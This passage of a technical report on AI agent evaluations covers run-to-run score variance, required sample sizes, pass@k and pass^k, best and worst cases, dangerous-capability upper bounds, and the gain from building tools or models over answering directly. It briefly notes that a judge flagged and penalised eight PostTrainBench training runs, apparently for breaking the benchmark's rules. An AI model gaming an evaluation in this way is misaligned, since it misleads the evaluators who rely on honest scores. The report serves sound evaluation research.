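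Repeating only the training would also take some care, because the agent reads its model's scores after each round and then chooses more data. A new seed changes those scores, so the agent would choose different data from the second round on unless the evaluators reused its original choices. If they did reuse them, the published deviations leave out variation in the agent's choices and understate how much a fresh run would vary.

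Even the published standard deviations are large enough to cast doubt on the comparison of scaffolds. If scores in the five subjects vary independently, Codex's average across them has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. In single runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex beat Claude Code by 1.7 points, which is less than that 2.1-point deviation, and CheetahClaw by 4.1 points, which is about twice it. These comparisons assume that DeepSeek's scores vary as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the published deviations.

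### An idea found in two runs out of four

Zhong and colleagues repeated whole runs on six Agent4Sci benchmarks, chosen to cover the full range of gains. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 three more times on each, for a total of four runs per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Improvement in each run | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9%, −0.3% | 0.5 ± 0.5 |
| DART-Eval | 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4%, 6.2% | 6.1 ± 0.3 |
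| TIDMAD | 7.4%, 7.7%, 7.1%, 7.8% | 7.5 ± 0.3 |
| CheMixHub | 11.9%, 12.4%, 10.7%, 11.3% | 11.6 ± 0.7 |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | 45.9 ± 1.5 |
| PFDelta | 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | 47.9 ± 19.6 |

On five benchmarks, the agent found similar improvements every time. On PFDelta, the result depended on whether the agent thought of training the network on the power-balance equations, which it did in two of the four runs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from engineering are stable, unlike gains from insight. The evidence for stable engineering gains is good, but PFDelta is their only example of an insight.

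Four runs are also too few to estimate precisely how often the agent would find the idea. Two successes in four are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%.

The main results used the run that scored 64.4%. If Zhong and colleagues had gotten the 29.4% run first, Opus's average over the 20 benchmarks would have fallen from 10.4% to about 8.7%, below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 9.6%. The order of the top two agents could therefore depend on a single idea in one run.

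Failed runs are also part of the variation, and evaluators can unintentionally hide them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 6.8% leaves out its failed first attempts on seven of the 20 benchmarks, so it reflects only runs in which the agent submitted something. If gains on those seven benchmarks were typical, scoring the failed attempts as zero would lower the average to about 4.4%, level with Codex.

### Ten runs of each coding agent

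Larger samples exist for tasks that cost less to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six combinations of model and scaffold on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at the temperature its developers suggest and ten times at temperature 0, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one.

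The share of faults fixed had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points between runs, depending on the combination. The best of ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. A developer who ran an old and a new version once each could easily see a 3-point improvement even if the new version were no better.

Temperature 0 did not make the results repeatable. At that setting, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, fixed between 18.2% and 21.4% of the faults from run to run. Rounding errors depend on how the hardware groups its calculations, and they can change which token is most likely. In two runs, another model, Qwen3-32B, produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded its search plan slightly differently. One run searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the fault.

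Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower the score. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its suggested temperature and 20.4% at 0. An evaluator who chose 0 for consistency would have underestimated the model by 11 points and still seen scores vary between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow. Agent4Sci only partly supports this, since its 12-hour runs gave nearly the same result each time on five of six problems. The number of tasks has a more predictable effect. Averaging over 500 tasks keeps the standard deviation to about 1.5 points. With 28 equally variable pass-or-fail tasks, it would be $\sqrt{500/28} = 4.2$ times as large, or about 6 points. Build tasks are expensive, so benchmarks tend to have few of them.

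### How many runs an evaluator needs

Bjarnason and colleagues give a standard formula for the number of runs per agent. If $\sigma$ is the deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, then

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The two $z$ values set the risks of error. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does, uses 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. For a 2-point difference and GPT-5.2's deviation of 2.4 on PostTrainBench,

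$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.80 \times 2.4}{2}\right)^2 = 22.6,$$

so each agent needs 23 runs of every task.

| Difference to detect | Runs if σ = 1.5 (typical on SWE-bench Verified) | Runs if σ = 2.4 (GPT-5.2 on PostTrainBench) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 91 |
| 2 points | 9 | 23 |
| 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. By the same formula, three runs per agent can reliably detect differences of about 5.5 points. Small samples need somewhat more runs than the formula gives, because it treats the standard deviation as known. A single run per agent is enough to detect a 10-point difference only if the evaluator already has a good estimate of the standard deviation from elsewhere.

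One pass over PostTrainBench uses up to $840 of GPU time, so 23 passes would cost up to about $19,000 per agent before model fees. Evaluators can get a more precise score for the same money by repeating the tasks that add most to the uncertainty. If all runs cost the same, the most efficient plan repeats each task in proportion to its weight times its standard deviation. For GPT-5.2, that product is 0.0746 × 40.8 = 3.04 for function calling and 0.2265 × 1.0 = 0.23 for AIME, so the plan repeats function calling about 13 times as often as AIME.

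### At least one success, or success every time

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it solves the same tasks every time. Evaluators can find out by comparing pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, with pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. The formula for pass@k appeared with MLE-bench. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate for the other measure is

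$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 50% over ten runs. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. The other solves every task in exactly five of the ten runs. Its pass@5 is 99.6% and its pass^5 is 0.4%.

Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold its developers trained it with, fixed 34.4% of the faults on one attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Devstral-2, a stronger model from Mistral, fixed 63.5% on one attempt in its better scaffold, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

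The introduction to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* mentions gaps of up to 24.9 points between the best and worst cases. In the detailed results, however, 24.9 points is the largest gain from one attempt to five, which covers only the optimistic part of the range. For DeepSWE-preview, the full range from pass^5 (the worst case) to pass@5 (the best case) is 37.4 points.

### Reporting the mean, the best or the worst

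The mean score across runs is the right figure for ranking agents and for predicting what one run will achieve. The worst score matters to someone who relies on every run, such as a company that lets an agent retrain a model each night without supervision. The best score matters to anyone who can run the agent repeatedly and recognise a good result, including many researchers and attackers.

The best of $k$ runs rises with $k$ even when the agent stays the same. For two runs with scores $X$ and $Y$,

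$$\max(X, Y) = \frac{X+Y}{2} + \frac{|X-Y|}{2}.$$

If both scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and deviation $\sigma$, their difference has a deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and its average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. The expected maximum is therefore

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} = \mu + 0.56\,\sigma.$$

For larger $k$, the multiplier comes from numerical integration. By symmetry, the expected worst score lies the same distance below the mean.

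The table applies this to GPT-5.2's results on PostTrainBench, which have a mean of 21.4 and a deviation of 2.4. PFDelta needs a different calculation because its results fall into two groups. The last column assumes that each run has a 50% chance of finding the idea and scores 64.9% with it and 31.0% without it.

| Runs | Multiplier of σ | Expected best, PostTrainBench | Expected best, PFDelta |
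|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21.4% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 22.8% | 56.4% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 23.4% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 24.2% | 63.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 25.1% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 27.4% | 64.9% |

A developer who reported the best of three passes would add 2.0 points to GPT-5.2's expected score, more than Opus 4.6's lead over it.

The normal-distribution formula predicts a best score of 78% from ten PFDelta runs, well above anything the agent achieved. Once one run has found the idea, more runs barely raise the best score. Evaluators should therefore check the individual scores before extrapolating from a mean and standard deviation.

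The same formula gives the benefit of splitting a time budget between two runs, which is the quantity $g$ in "Setting time and compute budgets". In the experiment by Cole and colleagues, choosing the better of two half-length runs by hidden test score gained 6.3 points, which implies a typical deviation of about 11 points between runs of the same task. Choosing by practice score gained only 4.0 points, so the agents got about two thirds of the possible benefit.

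### Dangerous capabilities and the upper tail

An inability claim has to cover an attacker's luckiest run, and a few failures say little about that. If an agent fails in all $n$ runs, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an attack fails in every run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate per attempt, $p$, is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. An attacker who makes $k$ independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed less than 10% of the time, evaluators need to show that $p$ is below about 1.05%, which takes about 285 runs without a success.

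Fewer runs can be enough when scores on a continuous scale all cluster far below the dangerous level, assuming no run will make a sudden jump. The two weaker PFDelta runs had a mean of 31.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. To someone who had seen only those runs, a score of 65% would have seemed impossible, at more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, but the same agent reached it in both of its other runs.

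Evaluators can look for such jumps with fewer runs by giving the agent the idea. For PFDelta, they could tell it to train on the power-balance equations and see whether it can carry out the plan. If it succeeds, the claim depends on an agent or attacker rarely thinking of the idea, which is weak protection because an attacker needs to think of it only once. If it fails, that is better evidence of inability than several more unaided runs, but only for the ideas the evaluators supplied.

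## Estimating how much the build route adds

To say how much building adds, an evaluator has to name a comparison route and state what each route could spend. Let $S_b(B_b)$ be the score by the build route with budget $B_b$, and let $S_c(B_c)$ be the score by the comparison route with budget $B_c$, on the same test items. The gain from building is

$$G = S_b(B_b) - S_c(B_c).$$

Evaluations usually compare an artifact with direct answers from the model that built it, but they can also compare it with an untrained base model or an existing program. The same artifact can score much higher than one of these baselines and lower than another.

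### Comparing the routes item by item

If each item is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. The table uses invented figures for a test of 100 problems.

| | Build route right | Build route wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Direct route wrong | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The net gain from building is 25 − 10 = 15 points. The build route solves 25 of the 60 problems that the direct route fails, a rescue share of 42%. Between them, the two routes solve 30 + 25 + 10 = 65 problems.

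Someone who has to pick one route for every problem needs the net difference between the two routes. The rescue share, the proportion of direct failures that the build route solves, matters when those failures are the evidence that an agent can't do something. An attacker who can try both routes and recognise a right answer achieves the combined result of 65.

When Tong and colleagues compared running a program with simulating it, the rescue share was 33.08/82.63 = 40%. If the two methods had succeeded independently, at least one would have been right in 58% of cases. The actual figure was about 50%, because the methods tended to succeed on the same problems. Assuming independence would therefore overstate what an attacker gains by trying both.

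A second direct attempt can also rescue failures. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem, trying again rescues 40% of its failures, almost as many as the build route rescued in the invented example. If it always solves the same 40 problems, trying again rescues none. The evaluator needs at least two direct runs to tell these cases apart.

### Splitting the score into stages

A low score by the build route can mean that the agent rarely gets an artifact working, or that its artifacts work but do badly. If $p$ is the chance of a working artifact, $q$ is its average score when it works and $f$ is the fallback score when it doesn't, then

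$$S_b = p\,q + (1-p)\,f.$$

On PostTrainBench, the fallback is the base model's score. In other settings, the agent could fall back on answering directly.

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides figures for each stage. GPT-4 received three solved examples of a task and wrote a Python function meant to solve any problem of that kind. It then tested the function on three more examples. If the function passed, GPT-4 or the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo used it on 240 new problems by turning each question into a call to the function.

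One of the six tasks was to find a meeting time that suited everyone. GPT-4 scored 55.6% when it answered directly and 100% with its tool, an apparent gain of 44.4 points. But only three of its five attempts to build a tool for this task passed the tests, and the 100% comes from a tool that worked. If GPT-4 answered directly whenever a build failed, its expected score would be

$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 55.6 = 82.2\%,$$

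a gain of 26.6 points. If failed builds scored zero, the gain would be only 4.4 points. Allowing three attempts would raise the chance of at least one working tool to $1 - 0.4^3 = 94\%$, although five attempts are too few to pin down the 60% on which this rests.

The score of a working tool also depends on which model uses it. With the same tool made by GPT-4 for putting five objects in order, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.7% and an older model, davinci, scored 11.6%. On a bracket-completion task, GPT-4 used its own tool less well than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, because it sometimes closed brackets itself before passing the sequence to the function.

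Evaluators also have to credit the right model for a gain. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scheduling score rose from 18.9% to 100% when it used a tool built by GPT-4, but all five of its attempts to build its own tool failed. Cai and colleagues found that its failed functions often worked only on the examples it had seen. The 81-point gain is therefore not evidence of GPT-3.5 Turbo's own indirect capability.

Evaluators can test the stages separately, which may take less work, by measuring how often the agent gets an artifact working and how well artifacts supplied by the evaluator perform. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the stages fail independently. As another invented example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a failed build scores zero.

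| Tasks | Chance of a working artifact | Score when it works | Score by the whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

The product of the averages is 25%, but the agent would really score 41%. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[pq] = \mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[q] + \operatorname{Cov}(p,q),$$

so the product is too low whenever the same tasks are hard at both stages. For an inability claim, this is the dangerous direction. The error also grows with the number of stages. Four stages with pass rates of 50% suggest an overall rate of 6%, but if the same half of the tasks pass every stage, the true rate is 50%. The overall score should therefore come from complete runs, and tests of single stages are useful for finding out why those runs fail.

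### Three baselines for PostTrainBench

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent on *PostTrainBench* in March 2026, scored 23.2%. That is 15.7 points above the base models' 7.5%, but only 5.1 points above the 18.1% the same models scored without training when the prompt included worked examples (few-shot prompting). The table breaks down the 5.1-point gain by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Base models, few-shot | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Weighted difference |
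|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.7% | 75.9% | +5.54 |
| GPQA | 22.6% | 25.5% | +0.65 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | +0.05 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.1% | 5.0% | −0.02 |
| HealthBench-Easy | 19.1% | 18.8% | −0.06 |
| GSM8K | 45.0% | 41.0% | −0.37 |
| HumanEval | 31.5% | 24.7% | −0.72 |
| Overall | 18.1% | 23.2% | +5.1 |

The whole gain comes from function calling. On the other six benchmarks together, ten hours of training did slightly worse than putting a few examples in the prompt. Part of the loss on HumanEval comes from the penalty for the eight runs that the judge flagged, so training that followed the rules might have done better. But three of the four base models scored 0% on function calling with few-shot prompting, which suggests that the examples didn't make the required format clear, and a better prompt might have removed some of the gain.

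The averages also hide large differences between base models. With few-shot prompting, Qwen3-4B scored 67.7% on HumanEval and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.5%. Training was clearly worthwhile for Gemma, which scored 37.3% after Opus 4.5 trained it in the run described earlier.

The benchmark fixes the prompt format so that any improvement over the 7.5% baseline has to come from training. Comparing the trained model with few-shot prompting shows whether training is worth the effort for someone who wants a better score.

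Neither shows whether the agent built something better than itself. That would require the agent's own score on the same questions, which *PostTrainBench* does not report. On AIME, Opus 4.6 almost certainly did not build a better model than itself. The models it trained averaged 5.0%, while the reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2025, which are older than Opus 4.6, averaged 71.8% on problems from the same competition. If Opus 4.6 itself scored 70%, to take an invented figure, its gain from building a model for AIME would be −65 points.

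PostTrainBench therefore measures skill at training models. It doesn't show that training a model lets agents get results they couldn't get by answering the questions themselves. A small model weaker than its builder can still be dangerous, since its owner can run many copies cheaply and no company can make it refuse. But that claim is about cost and safeguards and needs separate evidence.

### Programs that outplay their builders

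Games give clearer cases of an artifact that beats its builder. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program for each of 16 single-player text games and revised it up to 256 times, using feedback on illegal moves and on the reward, which runs from 0 to 1. In a separate condition, Flash chose the moves itself, and a program it had written rejected illegal ones.

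| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its own move checker | 0.745 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 0.844 |

The program scored 0.197 higher than its builder. The move checker alone added 0.072, so over a third of the gain may come from avoiding illegal moves. The program scored only 0.026 higher than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, doing better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight.

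The direct players, which chose moves unaided, also faced two disadvantages. Lou and colleagues removed the list of legal moves from some games to make the task more realistic, which probably hurt these models. The direct players also had no practice, whereas Flash revised its programs about 89 times on average while practising each game. A fairer comparison would let the direct players play as many practice games as Flash and keep notes.

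*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of research on tools, describes a more extreme version of this problem. In two benchmarks, every question was written for a particular tool, so a model without that tool lacked something it needed to answer. A large gain on such a test is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the comparison route had little chance of succeeding.

Another useful check is to have the builder use the artifact it made. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) reports that small models using a scaffold written by GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5-mini answering without examples in every setting of a code-search test. It concludes that the small models were not just copying GPT-5-mini's ability. But the small models were also trained, so the scaffold's contribution would be clearer if GPT-5-mini had used it too.

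### Spending the same amount on direct answers

An agent that builds something often gets hours of work and many attempts, while the direct route gets one short answer. To find out whether building itself helps, the evaluator should let the direct route do as much work, either by having the model reason for longer or by having it answer many times.

Suppose, using invented figures, that building a tool costs $35 and a direct attempt costs 5 cents, so the price of the tool would buy 700 independent attempts. Suppose also that someone can recognise a right answer. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, at least one of the 700 almost certainly will be, and building adds almost nothing. If the chance is one in a million, as it might be for a very long multiplication, 700 attempts produce a right answer only 0.07% of the time. This is why building helps most where direct attempts almost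 never succeed. If nobody can recognise the right answer, the evaluator could take the most common one, but this fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests both routes on browser games that keep running while the model thinks and in which the player sees only the screen. In the direct route, a model chose the moves during play. In the build route, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program, studied recordings of the program's play and revised it. The program then played without the model.

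Over 170 tasks, the programs that Qwen3.8-27B built averaged 47.8% progress towards the goal. RTC-2B, a small controller that the researchers had trained on other games, averaged 30.9%. The 16.9-point difference does not show how much the programs improved on Qwen's own play, because RTC-2B is a different and much smaller model. Qwen also played directly on 31 tasks, most of them difficult.

| Player | Game time per run | Average run | Best of four runs |
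|---|---|---|---|
| RTC-2B, direct | 180 seconds | 21.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct, planning 3 seconds of moves at a time | 180 seconds | 21.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct, with the benchmark's own scaffold | 180 seconds | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct, planning 6 seconds of moves at a time | 180 seconds | 26.5% | 36.9% |
| Program written by Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 480 seconds | 32.3% | 50.3% |

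The build route adds 10.5 points over RTC-2B, but 5.8 over the best version of Qwen playing directly. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.6 to 13.2, so that gain could be zero. An evaluator who had tried only the three-second setting would have overstated the gain over the builder.

The budgets are also unequal. A build run could try eight versions of its program for a minute each, or 480 seconds in total, and was scored on the best one, while a direct run was a single three-minute game. The best of four direct runs, which take 720 seconds in total, scores 36.9%, higher than the average build run. Qiu and colleagues don't report a score for the best of two direct runs, which would take 360 seconds, but it would be about 32.5% if extra direct runs help in the same proportion as extra build runs did on the full set of tasks. The gain from building may therefore disappear at equal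 game time.

The direct route compares even better when tokens are counted. A build run may use up to 256,000 output tokens, while the model's median reply in the six-second setting was 375 tokens, so a three-minute game takes roughly 11,000. The build route could still be better with a larger budget. The best of four programs beat the best of four direct runs by 13.5 points, with an interval that excludes zero, but the four build runs had more than twice as much game time.

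Much of any gain from building a program comes from speed. One program chose its moves in about 5 milliseconds, while Qwen usually took about 4 seconds to reply. Pausing the game while the model thinks would show how much better the program's decisions are, but not how well the model could do in a situation that doesn't pause.

### How many uses pay for a tool

An equal-cost comparison depends on how often someone will use the artifact. If building costs $F$, a direct answer costs $d$ and each use of the artifact costs $u$, the artifact pays for itself after

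$$n^* = \frac{F}{d-u}$$

uses, provided that $u$ is less than $d$. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Building cost | Direct answer | Use of the artifact | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $35 | $0.05 | $0.001 | 715 |
| Half of all builds fail | $70 on average | $0.05 | $0.001 | 1,429 |
| Direct answers need ten times the reasoning | $35 | $0.50 | $0.001 | 71 |

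The formula treats a direct answer and a use of the artifact as equally accurate. If their accuracy differs and someone can recognise right answers, the evaluator should divide $d$ and $u$ by their respective success rates to get the cost per right answer.

The tool-making study by Cai and colleagues aimed for this kind of saving. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If building a tool took ten GPT-4 calls (an invented number), it would cost 150 units, with one GPT-3.5 Turbo call as the unit. Each later problem would cost 1 unit instead of the 15 for a GPT-4 call, so the tool would pay for itself on the eleventh problem. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo answering directly, the tool would improve accuracy but never save money, because each use still takes a call to the same model.

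In *AutoHarness*, testing GPT-5.2 on 240 games cost about $640, or $2.67 per game, while the finished programs cost almost nothing to run. Lou and colleagues don't say what the programs cost to build. If each cost a hypothetical $20, it would recover that cost within eight games. Leaving out the building stage can also change which method appears to need the least computation. *What Are Tools Anyway?* found that its ranking of tool-using methods by computation changed drastically when it counted only the computation for using the tools.

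A company with a million routine questions can almost ignore the cost of building a tool or model, because it spreads that cost over all of them. An attacker who needs only one success can't do this, so a fair comparison sets the build route against direct attempts on the same budget.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator could estimate the gain from building as follows.

1. Choose a held-out test and decide what score would matter. Use the same items for every route, and count missing results as failures.
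2. Measure the builder's own direct score, trying several prompts and settings. Also score the starting material, such as the base model with few-shot prompting, and any public artifact that already does the task.
3. Set a budget for building, then give the direct route the same total budget for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. Report time, tokens and money separately, because the routes may rank differently on each.
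4. Run each route from start to finish several times (see "How much scores vary from run to run" for how many). Include failed builds, and state the fallback score.
5. Publish the result for every item, along with the net difference, the rescue share and the share solved by either route. Compare the rescue share with that of a second direct run.
6. If builds fail, give the agent a working artifact or a missing idea to find out which stage is holding it back.
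7. State the number of uses at which the artifact pays for itself, and whether the user in question would ever need that many.

An evaluator can test only the build routes that someone has thought of, so the estimate may be too low. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra lead further training of RTC-2B on Stack, a game in which the player drops blocks to build a tower of 30 layers. In a simulated version, the best retrained controller averaged 4 layers, while a program written by a person, using the same screen images and the same three-second delay, completed the tower in 14 of 16 games. An evaluator who had tested only direct play and further training would have concluded that the task was out of reach. The result shows that this list of routes was too short, but a model might not have been able to write the program, because its human author knew how the simulator drew the game.

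Evaluators can keep adding kinds of artifact until new ones no longer turn failures into successes. This makes an inability claim more credible, but it can't give a statistical bound, because the routes evaluators think of are not a random sample of those that exist. Evaluators can defend the claim better by finding something every route would need, such as unpublished laboratory measurements or a reliable way to score attempts. If an attacker can't get it, the argument also covers routes nobody has listed. The argument then depends on what the attacker can obtain as well as on the model, and if it relies on unpublished measurements, it fails once someone publishes them.
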